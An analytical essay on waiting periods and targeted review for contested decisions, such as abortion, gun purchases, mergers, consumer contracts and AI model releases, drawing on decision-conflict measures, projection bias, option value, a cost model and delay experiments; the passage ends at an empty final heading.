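# Universal waiting periods and targeted review for contested decisions

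## What waiting periods and targeted reviews are

A waiting period is a minimum time that must pass between requesting or announcing an action and taking it. Lawmakers have attached waiting periods to abortions, gun purchases, divorces, strikes and company mergers. Governments and AI companies now argue over comparable delays before the release of powerful AI models. Some of these rules delay every decision of a given kind, while others let most go ahead and delay only those that look doubtful or dangerous.

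In May 2012 Utah became the first US state to require a 72-hour wait before an abortion. *Do 72-Hour Waiting Periods and Two-Visit Requirements for Abortion Affect Women's Certainty?* (Roberts, Belusa and Turok, 2017) reports a survey of patients at four family planning facilities there. Most of the women were sure of their decision before the wait began and stayed sure. About 74 percent said the wait had not changed how certain they were. Losing certainty was far more common among the 8 percent who arrived highly conflicted than among those who arrived with little doubt. Roberts and colleagues concluded that a wait for everyone did not seem appropriate. They preferred that clinics assess each patient's certainty and encourage uncertain patients to take more time.

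The argument is appealing, but it depends on the clinics being able to tell who is in doubt. It also applies only to waits meant to benefit the person deciding, and many are meant to benefit someone else.

### Two designs

A universal wait applies to every decision of a given kind. A targeted review adds time or scrutiny only to cases that a screening step flags. The screening step may be a questionnaire, a laboratory test, a size threshold or an official's reading of a file.

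A screening step's sensitivity is the share of truly doubtful or dangerous cases that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of sound cases that it flags by mistake. A universal wait amounts to a screen that flags everybody, so both rates are 100 percent. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 applicants have real doubts, and that a questionnaire has a sensitivity of 75 percent and a false-positive rate of 10 percent. It flags 60 of the 80 doubters and 92 of the 920 others. The questionnaire therefore makes 152 people wait instead of all 1,000, but it lets 20 doubters go straight ahead. Whether that is better than a universal wait depends on how much waiting harms the people who did not need it and on how bad it is to miss a case.

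Roberts and colleagues set out which findings would favour which design. A universal wait would look warranted if certainty rose or fell for the vast majority of women, if these changes were spread evenly across groups of women, and if the wait affected different women from those the information visit had already affected. A patient-centred approach would look better if few women changed, if those few belonged to identifiable groups, and if the visit and the wait affected the same women. This test also applies to other decisions with little change, at least where the aim is to help the person deciding. But it leaves out how serious a mistake would be. A rare mistake may still justify a universal wait if it is grave enough and hard enough to spot in advance.

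The two designs can also work together. Under US merger law, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then wait, usually for 30 days, which gives officials time to pick out the few mergers that deserve a long investigation.

### Waiting before and cancelling after

"Cooling-off period" can mean either a waiting period or a cancellation right. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (Grossmann 2025) describes a waiting period as decoupling choice from action. A cancellation right gives the buyer a period after signing a contract in which to withdraw. It does not postpone the decision, so a buyer who was sure all along loses little or nothing. But it helps only where the decision can still be undone, as when a buyer can return a vacuum cleaner to the shop. It would not help after surgery, which is final, or after a developer has published an AI model for anyone to download, because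 the developer cannot recall the copies.

Doing nothing also has opposite effects under the two rules. A buyer who does nothing during a cancellation period keeps the contract, while a patient who does nothing after a compulsory wait does not have the operation, because she has to come back for it. Forgetfulness and the bother of acting therefore reduce cancellations and increase dropouts, though neither has much to do with what people want. This makes it hard to compare the number of buyers who cancel with the number of patients who drop out.

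### What a wait can be for

The most familiar purpose of a waiting period is to let emotion subside. Anger, fear and the excitement of a sale tend to fade by themselves, so waiting may be enough, and a sensible waiting period lasts about as long as the emotion. *Right of Withdrawal*, an entry in Max-EuP, an encyclopedia of European private law, lists this among the aims of cancellation rights, explaining that a consumer should be able to escape a rash contract and consider "with a clear head" whether he still needs it.

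A separate aim is to give people time to absorb information, which requires that they receive it before or during the wait. Supporters of abortion waits have argued that women arrive uninformed and need time to consider what the clinic tells them. Roberts and colleagues point out that this argument assumes most patients are still undecided when they arrive. The case is easier to make in consumer credit, because few people read a loan agreement properly when they sign it. Max-EuP mentions the chance to study complicated terms and compare them with other offers on the market.

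A waiting period can also protect people from pressure by giving them time away from the person applying it. Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don’t work* gives high-pressure selling as part of the reason for Australia's cooling-off period on unsolicited sales. A wait protects less against a controlling partner, who is still there when it ends, than against a salesman who leaves the house.

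Eidenmueller, a contract law scholar, groups the possible justifications for withdrawal rights in a similar way. The buyer may know less than the seller when they sign, something outside the buyer may distort his preferences, or the distortion may arise in the buyer himself.

Other waits are meant to give people besides the decider time to act, rather than to affect the decider's state of mind. Some give an outsider time to investigate, and their right length depends on how long an investigation takes. Some give third parties time to prepare, as when a hospital with notice of a strike moves its patients elsewhere. Both purposes appear in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed in June 2026. The order directs officials to design a voluntary scheme of pre-release review, in which someone outside the developer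 examines a model before the developer makes it available. It also provides for early access by selected "trusted partners", partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Early access could be useful for this even if the government's examination found nothing.

Judging whether a wait works therefore requires first identifying its purpose, because evidence against it for one purpose may not count against it for another. If hardly anyone reconsiders during a 72-hour wait, that is evidence that the wait doesn't calm or inform people. But a merger wait may have worked well even if no company reconsiders. Purposes also change over time. Atwell (2015), in *Cooling off periods in franchise contracts*, describes how cooling-off periods began as consumer protection and were later also defended as a remedy for behavioural biases (the predictable errors that psychologists find in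 people's choices).

### Doubt in one person and disputes between several

Two things can make a decision contested. One is decisional conflict, which is a person's own uncertainty about which option to choose. The other is disagreement among the parties the decision affects. Either can occur without the other.

Two companies about to merge seldom doubt the decision. Their boards have voted, and the objections come from customers, rivals and competition authorities. An AI developer about to release a model may be just as confident. Asking the companies or the developer how sure they are would reveal little about the danger, because much of the harm from a mistake falls on other people. A screening step therefore has to examine the merger or model itself, for example the companies' market shares or what the model can do.

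Some decisions are contested both within the person making them and among other people. A man who buys a gun in a rage may regret it a week later, and other people have a stake in what he does with it in the meantime. Abortion divides the public, but most of the patients in Utah were not conflicted about their own decision. When sponsors defend a waiting period as help for undecided patients, much of its support may still come from voters who object to abortion itself. Findings about patients' certainty will not settle that disagreement.

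### Measuring decisional conflict

Researchers usually measure a patient's doubt with the Decisional Conflict Scale, which O'Connor (1993), in *User Manual*, sets out in full. Patients first name the option they prefer. They then rate 16 statements, among them "I know the benefits of each option", "I am choosing without pressure from others" and "I feel sure about what to choose". Each answer counts from 0, for strong agreement, to 4, for strong disagreement, and

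score = (sum of the 16 answers ÷ 16) × 25.

Scores run from 0 (no conflict) to 100 (extremely high conflict). Researchers treat scores below 25 as low conflict, and people in this range tend to carry out their decision. Scores above 37.5 count as high conflict and are associated with delay or with feeling unsure about carrying out the choice.

The cutoffs for these bands are lower than their names suggest. A patient who agrees with seven of the statements and answers "neither agree nor disagree" to the other nine scores 39, which is in the high band even though she hasn't disagreed with anything.

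The total also mixes doubt with some of its causes. Three statements concern information, three the patient's values, three support from others and three uncertainty itself, while the last four ask whether the decision is a good one. A patient who strongly disagrees with all three information statements and strongly agrees with everything else scores 18.75, which is low conflict. A patient whose only complaint is pressure from others scores at most 6.25. A clinic that screened on the total alone would fail to flag confident patients who are badly informed or under pressure, whom a waiting period might be meant to protect. The scale has separate subscores for information and support, and a careful clinic would check those too.

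The scale is a fairly good predictor. O'Connor's *Validation of a decisional conflict scale* (1995) tested it on 909 people who were deciding about influenza vaccination or breast cancer screening. O'Connor's manual gives reliability coefficients above 0.78 and reports that scores differ between people who make a decision and people who put it off. It also cites a study in which people were 59 times more likely to change their minds for each one-unit rise in score. The unit is presumably one point on an alternative 1-to-5 scoring, equal to 25 points on the 0-to-100 scale, but a ratio that large still calls for some caution.

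*Decisional Conflict Scale Use over 20 Years*, a review of studies that used the scale, found that most did not report when in the course of the decision they measured conflict, which makes the scores difficult to interpret. This is a serious gap for waiting periods because a patient may score high before a consultation and low after it. Screening on arrival would then flag doubts that the consultation was about to resolve.

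The SURE test is a version for everyday practice with four yes-or-no questions. The *Ottawa Personal Decision Guide Form for Two*, a worksheet for people facing a choice, adapts them: do you know the benefits and risks of each option, are you clear about which matter most to you, do you have enough support and advice, and do you feel sure about the best choice? People who answer "no" to any of them are more likely to delay their decision. A clinic could turn these questions into a targeted review by offering extra time or counselling to anyone who answers "no" at least once.

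### When the time runs out

A rule with a reviewer needs a default on expiry, which determines what happens if the period ends before the reviewer acts. The decision may go ahead, as a merger does in the United States, or stay blocked, as the sale of a new medicine does until the Food and Drug Administration approves it.

The default determines who bears the consequences when a reviewer is slow or short of staff. If the decision goes ahead, the public bears the risk of anything the reviewer has not examined. If it stays blocked, the delay hurts the applicant, and the reviewer has less reason to hurry.

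The default also determines whether the government or the developer has to make a case. The AI company Anthropic has shared a draft federal AI safety bill with members of Congress. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, only the Department of Commerce could stop a release under the draft, and only by asking a federal judge to halt the model. A release would go ahead unless the department acted and the judge agreed. Under a licensing law, the developer would have to persuade the government first. Two laws could prescribe the same number of days and the same tests and still place this burden on different parties.

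Where nobody reviews, as with Utah's wait, the end of the period simply hands the choice back to the person who had to wait.

### Five example rules

Current and recent rules combine these features in quite different ways. Grossmann notes that some US states impose waiting periods for guns, while the federal government does not. Harrison describes the Australian doorstep rule.

| Decision | Who waits | How long | Who reviews | On expiry |
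|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion (Utah, law of 2012) | Every patient | 72 hours after an in-person information visit | No one | The patient may return for the procedure |
| Gun purchase (some US states) | Buyers whom the state's law covers | Usually a matter of days; varies by state | No one during the wait as such; the background check is a separate step | The buyer may collect the gun if the check raised no bar |
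| Doorstep sale (Australia) | No wait before signing; the buyer may cancel afterwards | 10 days | The buyer | The contract stands |
| Large merger (United States) | The merging companies | Usually 30 days, longer if officials ask for more information | Federal Trade Commission or Department of Justice | The merger may go ahead unless a court has stopped it |
| AI release (United States, order of June 2026) | Developers that volunteer, for models above a threshold of cyber capability | Up to 30 days | Federal government | The release may go ahead; the order creates no licence or clearance requirement |

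Merging companies must normally wait the full 30 days, whereas AI developers who choose to take part give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalized the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September.

The AI rule is nonetheless a clear example of targeted review. Under the order in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency decides, with the help of a classified test of cyber capabilities, which systems count as "covered frontier models" (a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time). Other models fall outside the early-access arrangement. But the order relies on developers to volunteer models still under development, so the review's sensitivity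 depends on their willingness and on the quality of the test. If the developer of a dangerous model doesn't volunteer it, the government may never flag it before release.

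## Theory: when making everyone wait beats screening

Economists offer two main reasons why waiting might improve a decision. People in a strong emotional state tend to misjudge what they will want later, so a pause may save them from a mistake. A calm person can also gain by waiting if new information is coming and the act is hard to undo. Both reasons support delay in some cases. Whether the law should delay every case depends on how common those cases are, how accurately screening can identify them, and how much the delay would burden everyone else.

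### Hot states and projection bias

The economist George Loewenstein distinguishes "hot" states, such as anger, hunger, fear or craving, from "cold" states in which such feelings are weak. People in a cold state underestimate how strongly a hot one will affect them. Once in a hot state, they underestimate its current influence on them, so they expect their present wishes to last. Waiting periods are mostly aimed at this second error.

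Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, built a general model of it. Projection bias is the tendency to exaggerate how closely one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. People usually foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate the size of the change. In the simplest version of the model,

predicted utility = (1 − α) × true utility in the future state + α × utility in the present state,

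where utility is the value a person gets from an outcome and α lies between 0 and 1. Someone with an α of 0 predicts correctly, while someone with an α of 1 assumes that she will always feel as she does now.

The clearest evidence comes from a 1998 experiment by Read and van Leeuwen. They asked office workers to choose a healthy or an unhealthy snack for delivery a week later, either right after lunch or late in the afternoon, when they would be hungry. Among workers who were hungry when they chose and would be hungry at delivery, 78 percent picked an unhealthy snack. Among those who had eaten and would again have eaten, 26 percent did. Loewenstein and colleagues treat these two figures as true preferences, because the workers chose and received the snack in the same state. Among workers who were hungry when they chose a snack for after lunch, 42 percent picked an unhealthy one, so they had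 adjusted only about 70 percent of the way to the preferences they would have when full. If such percentages can stand in for utility, α is about 0.3 for this group and about 0.4 for workers who chose after lunch for a hungry afternoon, 56 percent of whom picked an unhealthy snack.

Suppose an exercise bike costs $350, and a shopper would be keen on using it half of all days and bored with it the other half. The bike would be worth $500 to her if she were always keen and $100 if she were always bored, so it is really worth $300 and she should not buy it. With an α of 0.4, she values it at 0.6 × $300 + 0.4 × $500 = $380 on a keen day and at $220 on a bored one. If people like her had only one chance to buy, projection bias would be as likely to make them miss good purchases as make bad ones. But the shop is open every day, so she will buy on the first keen day, and returning the bike is harder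 than buying it. In the model of Loewenstein and colleagues, this combination of repeated chances and difficult reversal produces too many purchases on average.

A waiting period would make her confirm the order on another day, when she may be bored. An early abstract of *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* lists mandatory cooling-off periods among the policies that might make people better off. But if she can order again, she will eventually be keen both when she orders and when she confirms, and she will buy the bike anyway. A wait works better when the excitement comes from something unlikely to recur, such as a salesman's persuasive pitch.

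The wait must also last long enough for the state to change. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study of 168 cancer patients in end-of-life care, whose will to live fluctuated by an average of 30 percent over 12 hours and by more than 60 percent over 30 days. An overnight wait would be long enough for some of these swings but too short for the larger ones.

Projection bias is also a reason to prefer a waiting period before a purchase over a right to cancel afterwards. People value things more once they own them. In one experiment, people given a coffee mug asked an average of $6.37 for it, while people without one offered $1.85. Buyers underestimate this change, so they may sign believing they can easily send the goods back, and then keep them. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that this makes money-back guarantees cheaper for retailers to offer.

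### Limits of the behavioural case

A calm decision is not always better. In a survey described by Loewenstein and colleagues, 10 percent of healthy people said they would accept gruelling chemotherapy to live three months longer, compared with 42 percent of current cancer patients. A natural explanation is that healthy people fail to foresee how much a day of life is worth to someone who is dying. Delay therefore helps when it brings a person closer to the state in which she will live with the outcome. That is likely for a purchase made in excitement, but less obvious for a decision about pain or terminal illness.

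Many people also impose waits on themselves, such as counting to ten before answering or never buying a car on the first visit to a dealer. These habits reduce what a compulsory wait can add, but they are unlikely to remove the problem entirely, because people seem to learn slowly from experience. In an experiment with five rounds of trading, buyers learned to raise bids that had been too low, but they bid too low again when the experimenters introduced a new object.

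Sellers may also adapt to the rule, as the firm does in Michel and Stenzel's (2021) *Model-based evaluation of cooling-off policies*, which analyses a market where consumers have projection bias. In this model, neither a mandatory cooling-off period nor a return policy is better in general, and neither is certain to benefit consumers. The case for a wait therefore depends on the market, even when consumers have the bias.

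### Helping some people at little cost to others

A waiting period may mostly delay people who are not making a mistake. *Regulation for Conservatives* (Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2003) proposed a standard for such cases called asymmetric paternalism, which favours rules that greatly help people who err and place little burden on people who don't. A default is a good candidate if people who know what they want can change it by ticking a box.

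Grossmann argues that waiting periods do not meet this standard because they delay everyone who wishes to act, including people who have already thought carefully. He connects this with the philosopher Joel Feinberg's older distinction between "soft" paternalism, which prevents ill-informed or otherwise involuntary choices, and "hard" paternalism, which overrides voluntary ones. A compulsory wait is soft paternalism when applied to a rash applicant, but closer to hard paternalism when applied to a careful one.

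Grossmann is right that a universal wait does not distinguish between the two. But the standard concerns how much careful people lose, and a rule can apply to everybody while most of them lose almost nothing. A confident buyer loses very little by having ten days to cancel, whereas someone who must wait seventy-two hours and make a second journey to a distant clinic loses considerably more. Whether a wait counts as asymmetric therefore depends on how large its burdens are and how many people bear them.

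### The value of keeping an option open

The other argument for delay does not depend on bias. Arrow and Fisher made it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), for decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. The gain from postponing an irreversible decision until more is known is now called quasi-option value. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis, explains it with the example of a forest that a government could convert to farmland now or leave standing for the time being.

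Suppose there are two periods and farming yields 100 in each. The standing forest yields 20 in the first period. There is a 50% chance that it turns out to contain valuable genetic material, in which case it will be worth 300 in the second period. Otherwise it will be worth 40.

- Converting the forest now yields 100 + 100 = 200.
- Committing now to preserve it for good yields 20 + 170 = 190 on average.
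- Waiting, and then choosing whichever use is better, yields 20 + ½ × 300 + ½ × 100 = 220 on average.

If the government must commit now to either farming or preservation, farming is better. Waiting is better than both, because the government can still convert the forest to farmland if it proves ordinary. The quasi-option value is 20, the gain from waiting rather than farming immediately.

Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, stress that this premium on flexibility doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Even a decision-maker who cares only about average outcomes should value flexibility. The argument does require uncertainty, an act that is hard to reverse, and a real prospect of learning. The OECD points out that delay gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved. Delay also gains nothing if nobody looks for the information during the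 wait.

Fisher and Hanemann assume that information arrives whatever the decision-maker does, either with time or from a separate research programme. That is often untrue. Some side effects of a drug become visible only after many thousands of people have taken it, so delaying the launch will not reveal them.

Waiting is not always the cautious choice, either. Fisher and Hanemann consider a town that is polluting a lake. If the town delays building a treatment plant, the lake may pass a point after which the trout never return, even when the water is clean again. If it builds the plant and later finds that the lake was safe, it can resume polluting. In this case, the prospect of better information strengthens the case for acting at once.

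Estimates of how much quasi-option value matters differ widely. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. It also cites a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa. Their answers implied that they would require compensation for giving up a year of learning, equal to more than 75 percent of what they would pay for the improvement. The sample was small, so this figure is only suggestive.

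These arguments give people a reason to wait, but they don't yet justify a law requiring it. Someone who understands the value of information and bears all the consequences will wait voluntarily. A legal requirement is justified only if the decider overlooks what he could learn or someone else bears the loss from a mistake.

### A model of the choice

The two arguments can go into one calculation. Call a case doubtful if delay would do some good in it, either because the person would reconsider or because a reviewer would discover a danger. Let

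- p be the share of cases that are doubtful,
- b the average benefit of delay in a doubtful case,
- c the cost of delay in any case,
- s the cost of screening one case,
- q the screen's sensitivity, and
- f its false-positive rate.

The benefit b is an average over doubtful cases. If a wait uncovers a mistake in one of every five such cases, and each mistake would have cost $10,000, b is $2,000. b is small when the act is easy to reverse, and zero when nobody learns or reconsiders anything during the wait.

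A universal wait delays everyone and helps the doubtful cases, so its net benefit per case is

pb − c.

The forest fits this formula. The chance that conversion would be a mistake is one half, avoiding the mistake is worth 300 − 100 = 200, and waiting one period loses 100 − 20 = 80. The net gain from waiting is therefore ½ × 200 − 80 = 20.

Targeted review helps only the doubtful cases that the screen catches, a share pq of all cases. It delays these and also the sound cases that the screen flags by mistake, a share (1 − p)f. It must also pay for the screening. Its net benefit per case is

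pqb − [pq + (1 − p)f]c − s.

Subtracting one expression from the other shows that the universal wait is better when

p(1 − q)b + s > c[1 − pq − (1 − p)f].

Making everyone wait is better than screening when the added benefits outweigh the added harm. A universal wait helps the doubtful cases that the screen would have missed and saves the cost of the screen, but it also delays everyone the screen would have let through.

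In this example, p is 0.08, roughly the share of patients who arrived highly conflicted in the Utah survey. The other values, q = 0.8, f = 0.1 and s = 0.1c, are illustrative. Of 1,000 people, 80 are doubtful. The screen flags 64 of them and 92 of the other 920, so 156 people wait. Their delay costs 156c and screening everyone costs 100c, for a total of 256c to help 64 people, or 4c each. Targeted review beats doing nothing if b exceeds 4c.

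Making all 1,000 people wait would delay another 844 and save the 100c spent on screening, for a net extra cost of 744c. It would also reach the 16 doubters the screen missed, at 46.5c each, so it beats targeted review only if b exceeds 46.5c. If the delay costs a typical person $200, targeted review is worthwhile when the delay is worth more than $800 to a doubter, and a universal wait is better only above $9,300.

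These thresholds move a great deal when the assumptions change:

| Share doubtful (p) | Sensitivity (q) | Targeted review beats doing nothing | Universal wait beats doing nothing | Universal wait beats targeted review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.8 | b above 4c | b above 12.5c | b above 46.5c |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | b above 1.4c | b above 2c | b above 4.5c |
| 0.08 | 0.3 | b above 9c | b above 12.5c | b above 14c |

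When half of all cases are doubtful, fewer people can be spared an unnecessary wait and more can be helped by waiting, so the threshold for a universal wait falls to 4.5c. When doubtful cases stay rare but the screen catches only 30 percent of them, the threshold falls to 14c. With these costs and this false-positive rate, a screen that catches less than about 21 percent of doubtful cases is never the best option, because either a universal wait or no wait does better at any value of b.

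The choice also depends on how much screening costs relative to waiting. In the first row of the table, a universal wait beats targeted review at any value of b once screening a case costs more than about 0.84c, but it beats doing nothing only if b exceeds 12.5c. This may explain why lawmakers seldom screen for rashness in ordinary consumer contracts. Asking every buyer how sure they are would probably cost more than giving everyone the right to cancel.

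### Relaxing the assumptions

The model assumes that everyone loses the same amount from delay. A few people may lose far more than the rest, for instance because they have an urgent medical problem or must travel a long way twice. Suppose that one person in 50 loses 50c and the others lose c. The average loss almost doubles, and the universal wait beats targeted review only above about 98c. Lawmakers can exempt urgent cases, but that means screening for urgency rather than doubt, which will also produce errors.

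Patients may also hide their doubts if they know that one hesitant answer will delay them by three days. If half of the doubters whom the screen would have caught do so, sensitivity drops from 0.8 to 0.4 and the threshold for a universal wait drops from 46.5c to about 16c. A clinic could avoid this by offering extra time instead of imposing it, since nobody would then gain by lying, but an impulsive person may well refuse the offer.

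Projection bias is a harder problem because it involves no lying. A man who is furious, or in love, may sincerely report that he is sure, since he expects to feel the same next month. A questionnaire about certainty will miss people who are confidently mistaken, although it will identify those who feel torn. Where rashness is the concern, a screen should probably use circumstances instead, such as whether a salesman called uninvited or how long the person has been considering the purchase. If such signs are unavailable or unreliable, the low-sensitivity row of the table applies, and the case for making everyone wait is much stronger.

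Flagged applicants may also infer that an official considers them unstable, ill-informed or dangerous, which can hurt even if the delay is trivial. If this stigma is as bad as the delay, so that each flagged person loses another c, the threshold for a universal wait falls from 46.5c to 36.75c. If it is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 17.25c. A universal wait carries less of this stigma because it doesn't single anyone out, though a whole group, such as women seeking abortions, may take it to mean that the state doubts their judgement.

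An average error rate can hide a screener's bias against one group. If a screen wrongly flags 5 percent of sound cases in a majority group, which makes up four-fifths of applicants, and 30 percent in a minority group, the overall false-positive rate is still 10 percent, so the model's thresholds don't change. Yet a minority applicant with a sound case is six times as likely to have to wait as a majority applicant with one. The model adds up harm without regard to who bears it, and someone who cares about equal treatment could reasonably prefer a universal wait even where it does more harm in total. A fixed questionnaire leaves less room for prejudice than an official's discretion, but its questions may still suit one group better than another.

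Harm to third parties changes the calculation most. When a gun, a merger or an AI model may injure people who had no say in the decision, b must include their losses and can be thousands of times larger than c. But dangerous cases may also be very rare. Suppose one case in 10,000 is dangerous, a screen catches 95 percent of these, and f and s are as before. A universal wait then beats targeted review only if b exceeds about 160,000c. If delay costs $10,000 a case, the wait would have to avert about $1.6 billion of harm in each dangerous case. If the screen catches only half of the dangerous cases, the threshold falls to about $160 million.

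Delay can also harm third parties, such as patients who need a new drug, and c should include that harm.

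## Controlled experiments on delay and on decision support

The case for any wait depends on b, the good that delay does in a doubtful case. It is hard to estimate b from laws, because people who wait under a law may differ in many ways from those who don't. In an experiment, researchers can decide at random who must wait. The two groups are then alike on average, so a large difference in their choices is probably due to the delay. But most of these experiments have used short delays and small sums.

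### Cooling off after an unfair offer

Several experiments use the ultimatum game, in which one player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money. If the other player, the responder, accepts, they split it that way. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Responders often refuse low offers even though this costs them money. If they do so out of anger, they should refuse less often after a pause.

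*Let me sleep on it* (Grimm and Mengel, 2010) reports an experiment on whether a delay changes how people respond to offers. At Maastricht University, 168 students played in pairs, with one player offering the other a share of €10. Half of the responders answered as soon as they saw the offer, while the others first filled in a questionnaire, which took about ten minutes. Nobody who had to answer at once accepted an offer of €1, but 66 percent accepted it after the delay. For offers of €2, acceptance rose from 16 to 75 percent. The delay made no significant difference to the acceptance of higher offers.

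These effects are very large for a ten-minute delay, but they come from very few people, because each version of the game had only 42 responders and many of them received better offers. Accepting €1 also isn't clearly the better decision. It leaves the responder richer, but someone who refuses on principle hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Grimm and Mengel ask which of the two answers reflects what people really want.

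The delay, which proposers knew about in advance from the instructions, also changed their best offer. At the acceptance rates in the experiment, a selfish proposer would have earned the most by offering half when the responder answered at once, but only €1 or €2 when the responder had to wait. A compulsory pause in a negotiation may therefore help the party whose behaviour caused the anger.

An earlier and much larger experiment found a much smaller effect. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, recruited 1,250 people online, mostly university students. Proposers could offer to split ten units evenly or to keep eight and give two. Responders answered, and 24 hours later an email invited them to reconsider. Each unit was worth €1 in cash in one version, and in the other it was a lottery ticket worth €1 on average, with a chance of winning one of six €500 prizes.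 Refusals of the unequal split fell only from 42.6 to 39.4 percent in the cash version, but from 27.7 to 20.5 percent in the lottery version.

Oechssler and colleagues conclude that cooling off works when people see the stakes as high, but the evidence is thin. Of the 112 lottery players who received the unequal offer, 11 switched from refusing to accepting and three switched the other way. That is statistically significant on the paper's one-sided test but narrowly misses the usual threshold on a two-sided test. Refusals fell by about seven percentage points in the lottery version and three in the other, and with groups of this size that gap is too small to show that the lottery made a difference.

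A more serious weakness is that every responder had the 24-hour delay. No comparison group could answer again immediately, so some people may have changed their answer simply because someone asked them again.

The two experiments also resemble different legal rules. The Maastricht responders could not act until the delay was over, as in a waiting period. The online responders had already answered, and the roughly 7 percent who ignored the email kept their first answer, as a buyer who does nothing keeps a contract. People may also be reluctant to contradict their first answer, which could help explain why a ten-minute delay seemed to have more effect than a one-day delay, though the experiments differed in other ways too.

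### Choosing between sooner and later

Waiting may also help people who are impatient rather than angry. In *Waiting to Choose*, Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2016) report three experiments on this. In the first, 122 online workers earned $20 for a session of about three hours in which they counted the zeros in a series of tables. Each table took about a minute. The workers chose how many tables to do in the first of two one-hour work periods and how many to put off until the second. If they put work off, they usually had to do more tables. Under one set of terms, for example, they could do 40 in the first period or 60 in the second.

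Workers who chose as soon as they learned the terms assigned an average of 30.4 tables to the first period. Those who had to wait an hour after learning the terms assigned about five more, or 17 percent. The share of choices that put all the work in the first period rose from 46 to 73 percent.

The online workers could have asked someone for advice during that hour. The second experiment therefore took place in a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, where 72 people each earned $50 and could not use their phones or talk to one another. An hour's wait again led them to do more of the work early, by 14 percent. Among these studies, this comes closest to a replication, though the same team ran both experiments.

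The third experiment involved 258 customers of a small grocery shop in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Each received a coupon for one bag of flour, weighing about a kilogram, and the coupon's value grew by one bag a day, up to five. Some customers could redeem it immediately, while others had to wait a day before it was worth anything. Of those who could redeem it immediately, 25 percent did so at the first opportunity, for a single bag, compared with 9 percent of those who had to wait.

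This result is harder to interpret. Redeeming early was more convenient for the first group, who were already in the shop, than for the second, who had to come back to get any flour at all. People who doubted that the shop would honour the coupon later also had more reason to use it at once. Imas and colleagues adjusted for distance from the shop and for trust in other people, but they accept that this may not remove the problem.

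Fewer customers in the waiting group redeemed their coupons at the first chance, but those who passed it up redeemed 0.73 days sooner than customers in the other groups who did the same. Together, these results imply that the waiting group collected no more flour on average.

Other experiments on delay have had mixed results. Imas and colleagues cite one by Dai and Fishbach in which people made more patient choices if they learned about the options a month in advance. Other things can change in a month, however, including what people know. Imas and colleagues also cite an experiment by Andersen and colleagues in which time for reflection did not change how people behaved in games about sharing money or cheating.

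### Time alone or time to think

One group in the online experiment helps to separate the two. These workers also had a free hour before choosing, but they learned the terms only when it was over. Their choices did not differ significantly from those of people who chose at once. Apparently, the free hour made a difference only when people knew during it what they would be deciding.

Another group chose immediately, but for work that would begin an hour later. They moved only about one extra table to the first period, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the effect of waiting doesn't seem to come mainly from the work being further in the future.

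Waiting also did not make people more thoughtful in general. In the laboratory, participants also answered trick questions that tempt people into a quick but wrong answer. They had not seen these questions before the wait. Those who had waited averaged 2.00 out of 3, and the others averaged 1.97.

In the Maastricht experiment, by contrast, a distraction seems to have been enough. Responders spent the delay answering questions, which left them little time to think about the offer. Some questions were trivial, such as their favourite colour, while others resembled an intelligence test or concerned social justice. The type of questionnaire made no significant difference.

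Both findings can be true if delay affects different mistakes differently. Anger may fade while a person thinks about something else, but a plan improves only if she thinks about it. Even for anger, the evidence is not clear-cut. In the experiment by Oechssler and colleagues, responders with unequal offers still reported more anger than other responders when they made their final decision a day later. Most of the lottery players who switched to accepting said that two tickets were better than none, which sounds more like calculation than a change of mood.

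It is unclear whether a screen could pick out the people whom delay helps. Imas and colleagues found no sign that the wait had a larger effect on people who did badly on the trick questions, but with only 72 participants they could not rule it out. *A History of Violence*, which seems to draw on the same work in Congo, is more encouraging. People who had been directly exposed to violence were more likely to choose a smaller, immediate reward, and a delay between information and choice narrowed the gap between them and others.

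### What people expect a wait to do

In a more recent experiment, Grossmann studied the people who make the rules. In November 2023 he asked 2,702 Americans to set limits for someone playing a game of chance. The player could open up to 25 boxes, each worth $20, but one hidden "curveball" would wipe out all the winnings. Respondents could cap the number of boxes. One group of 690 could also make the player wait a day before choosing, and 38.7 percent did.

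Respondents expected a day's reflection to make the average player slightly more cautious, opening about 11 boxes instead of 12. Yet they did not relax the cap when they could also impose a wait. About 65 percent of those with both options set a cap, compared with 68 percent of those who could set only a cap. Respondents added the wait to the cap, which casts some doubt on the hope that lawmakers will accept waiting periods as a milder substitute for bans. But the setting was artificial, and respondents gave up nothing by imposing both rules. Only four people played under these rules, so the experiment can't show whether a day's wait makes players more cautious.

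### What the laboratory leaves out

In the earlier model's terms, the delay experiments provide evidence about b but almost none about c, the cost of waiting. The online workers were paid for a session of the same planned length whether they waited or not. None of them had to arrange childcare, miss a day's wages or drive back to a distant clinic. Only the shop experiment required a second trip, and that trip itself may have changed people's choices.

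The stakes were also small, which could bias the results in either direction. Large stakes can provoke stronger emotions, so a pause would have more to correct. But people think longer about serious decisions before they act, so a compulsory wait may add little. Most of the Utah patients, for instance, were already sure when they arrived.

Delays in experiments also differ from waits required by law. Participants in an experiment have volunteered, are usually paid, and have no reason to take the delay personally. A patient who believes that legislators imposed a wait because they disapprove of her choice may spend it resenting them instead of reconsidering.

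### Explaining instead of delaying

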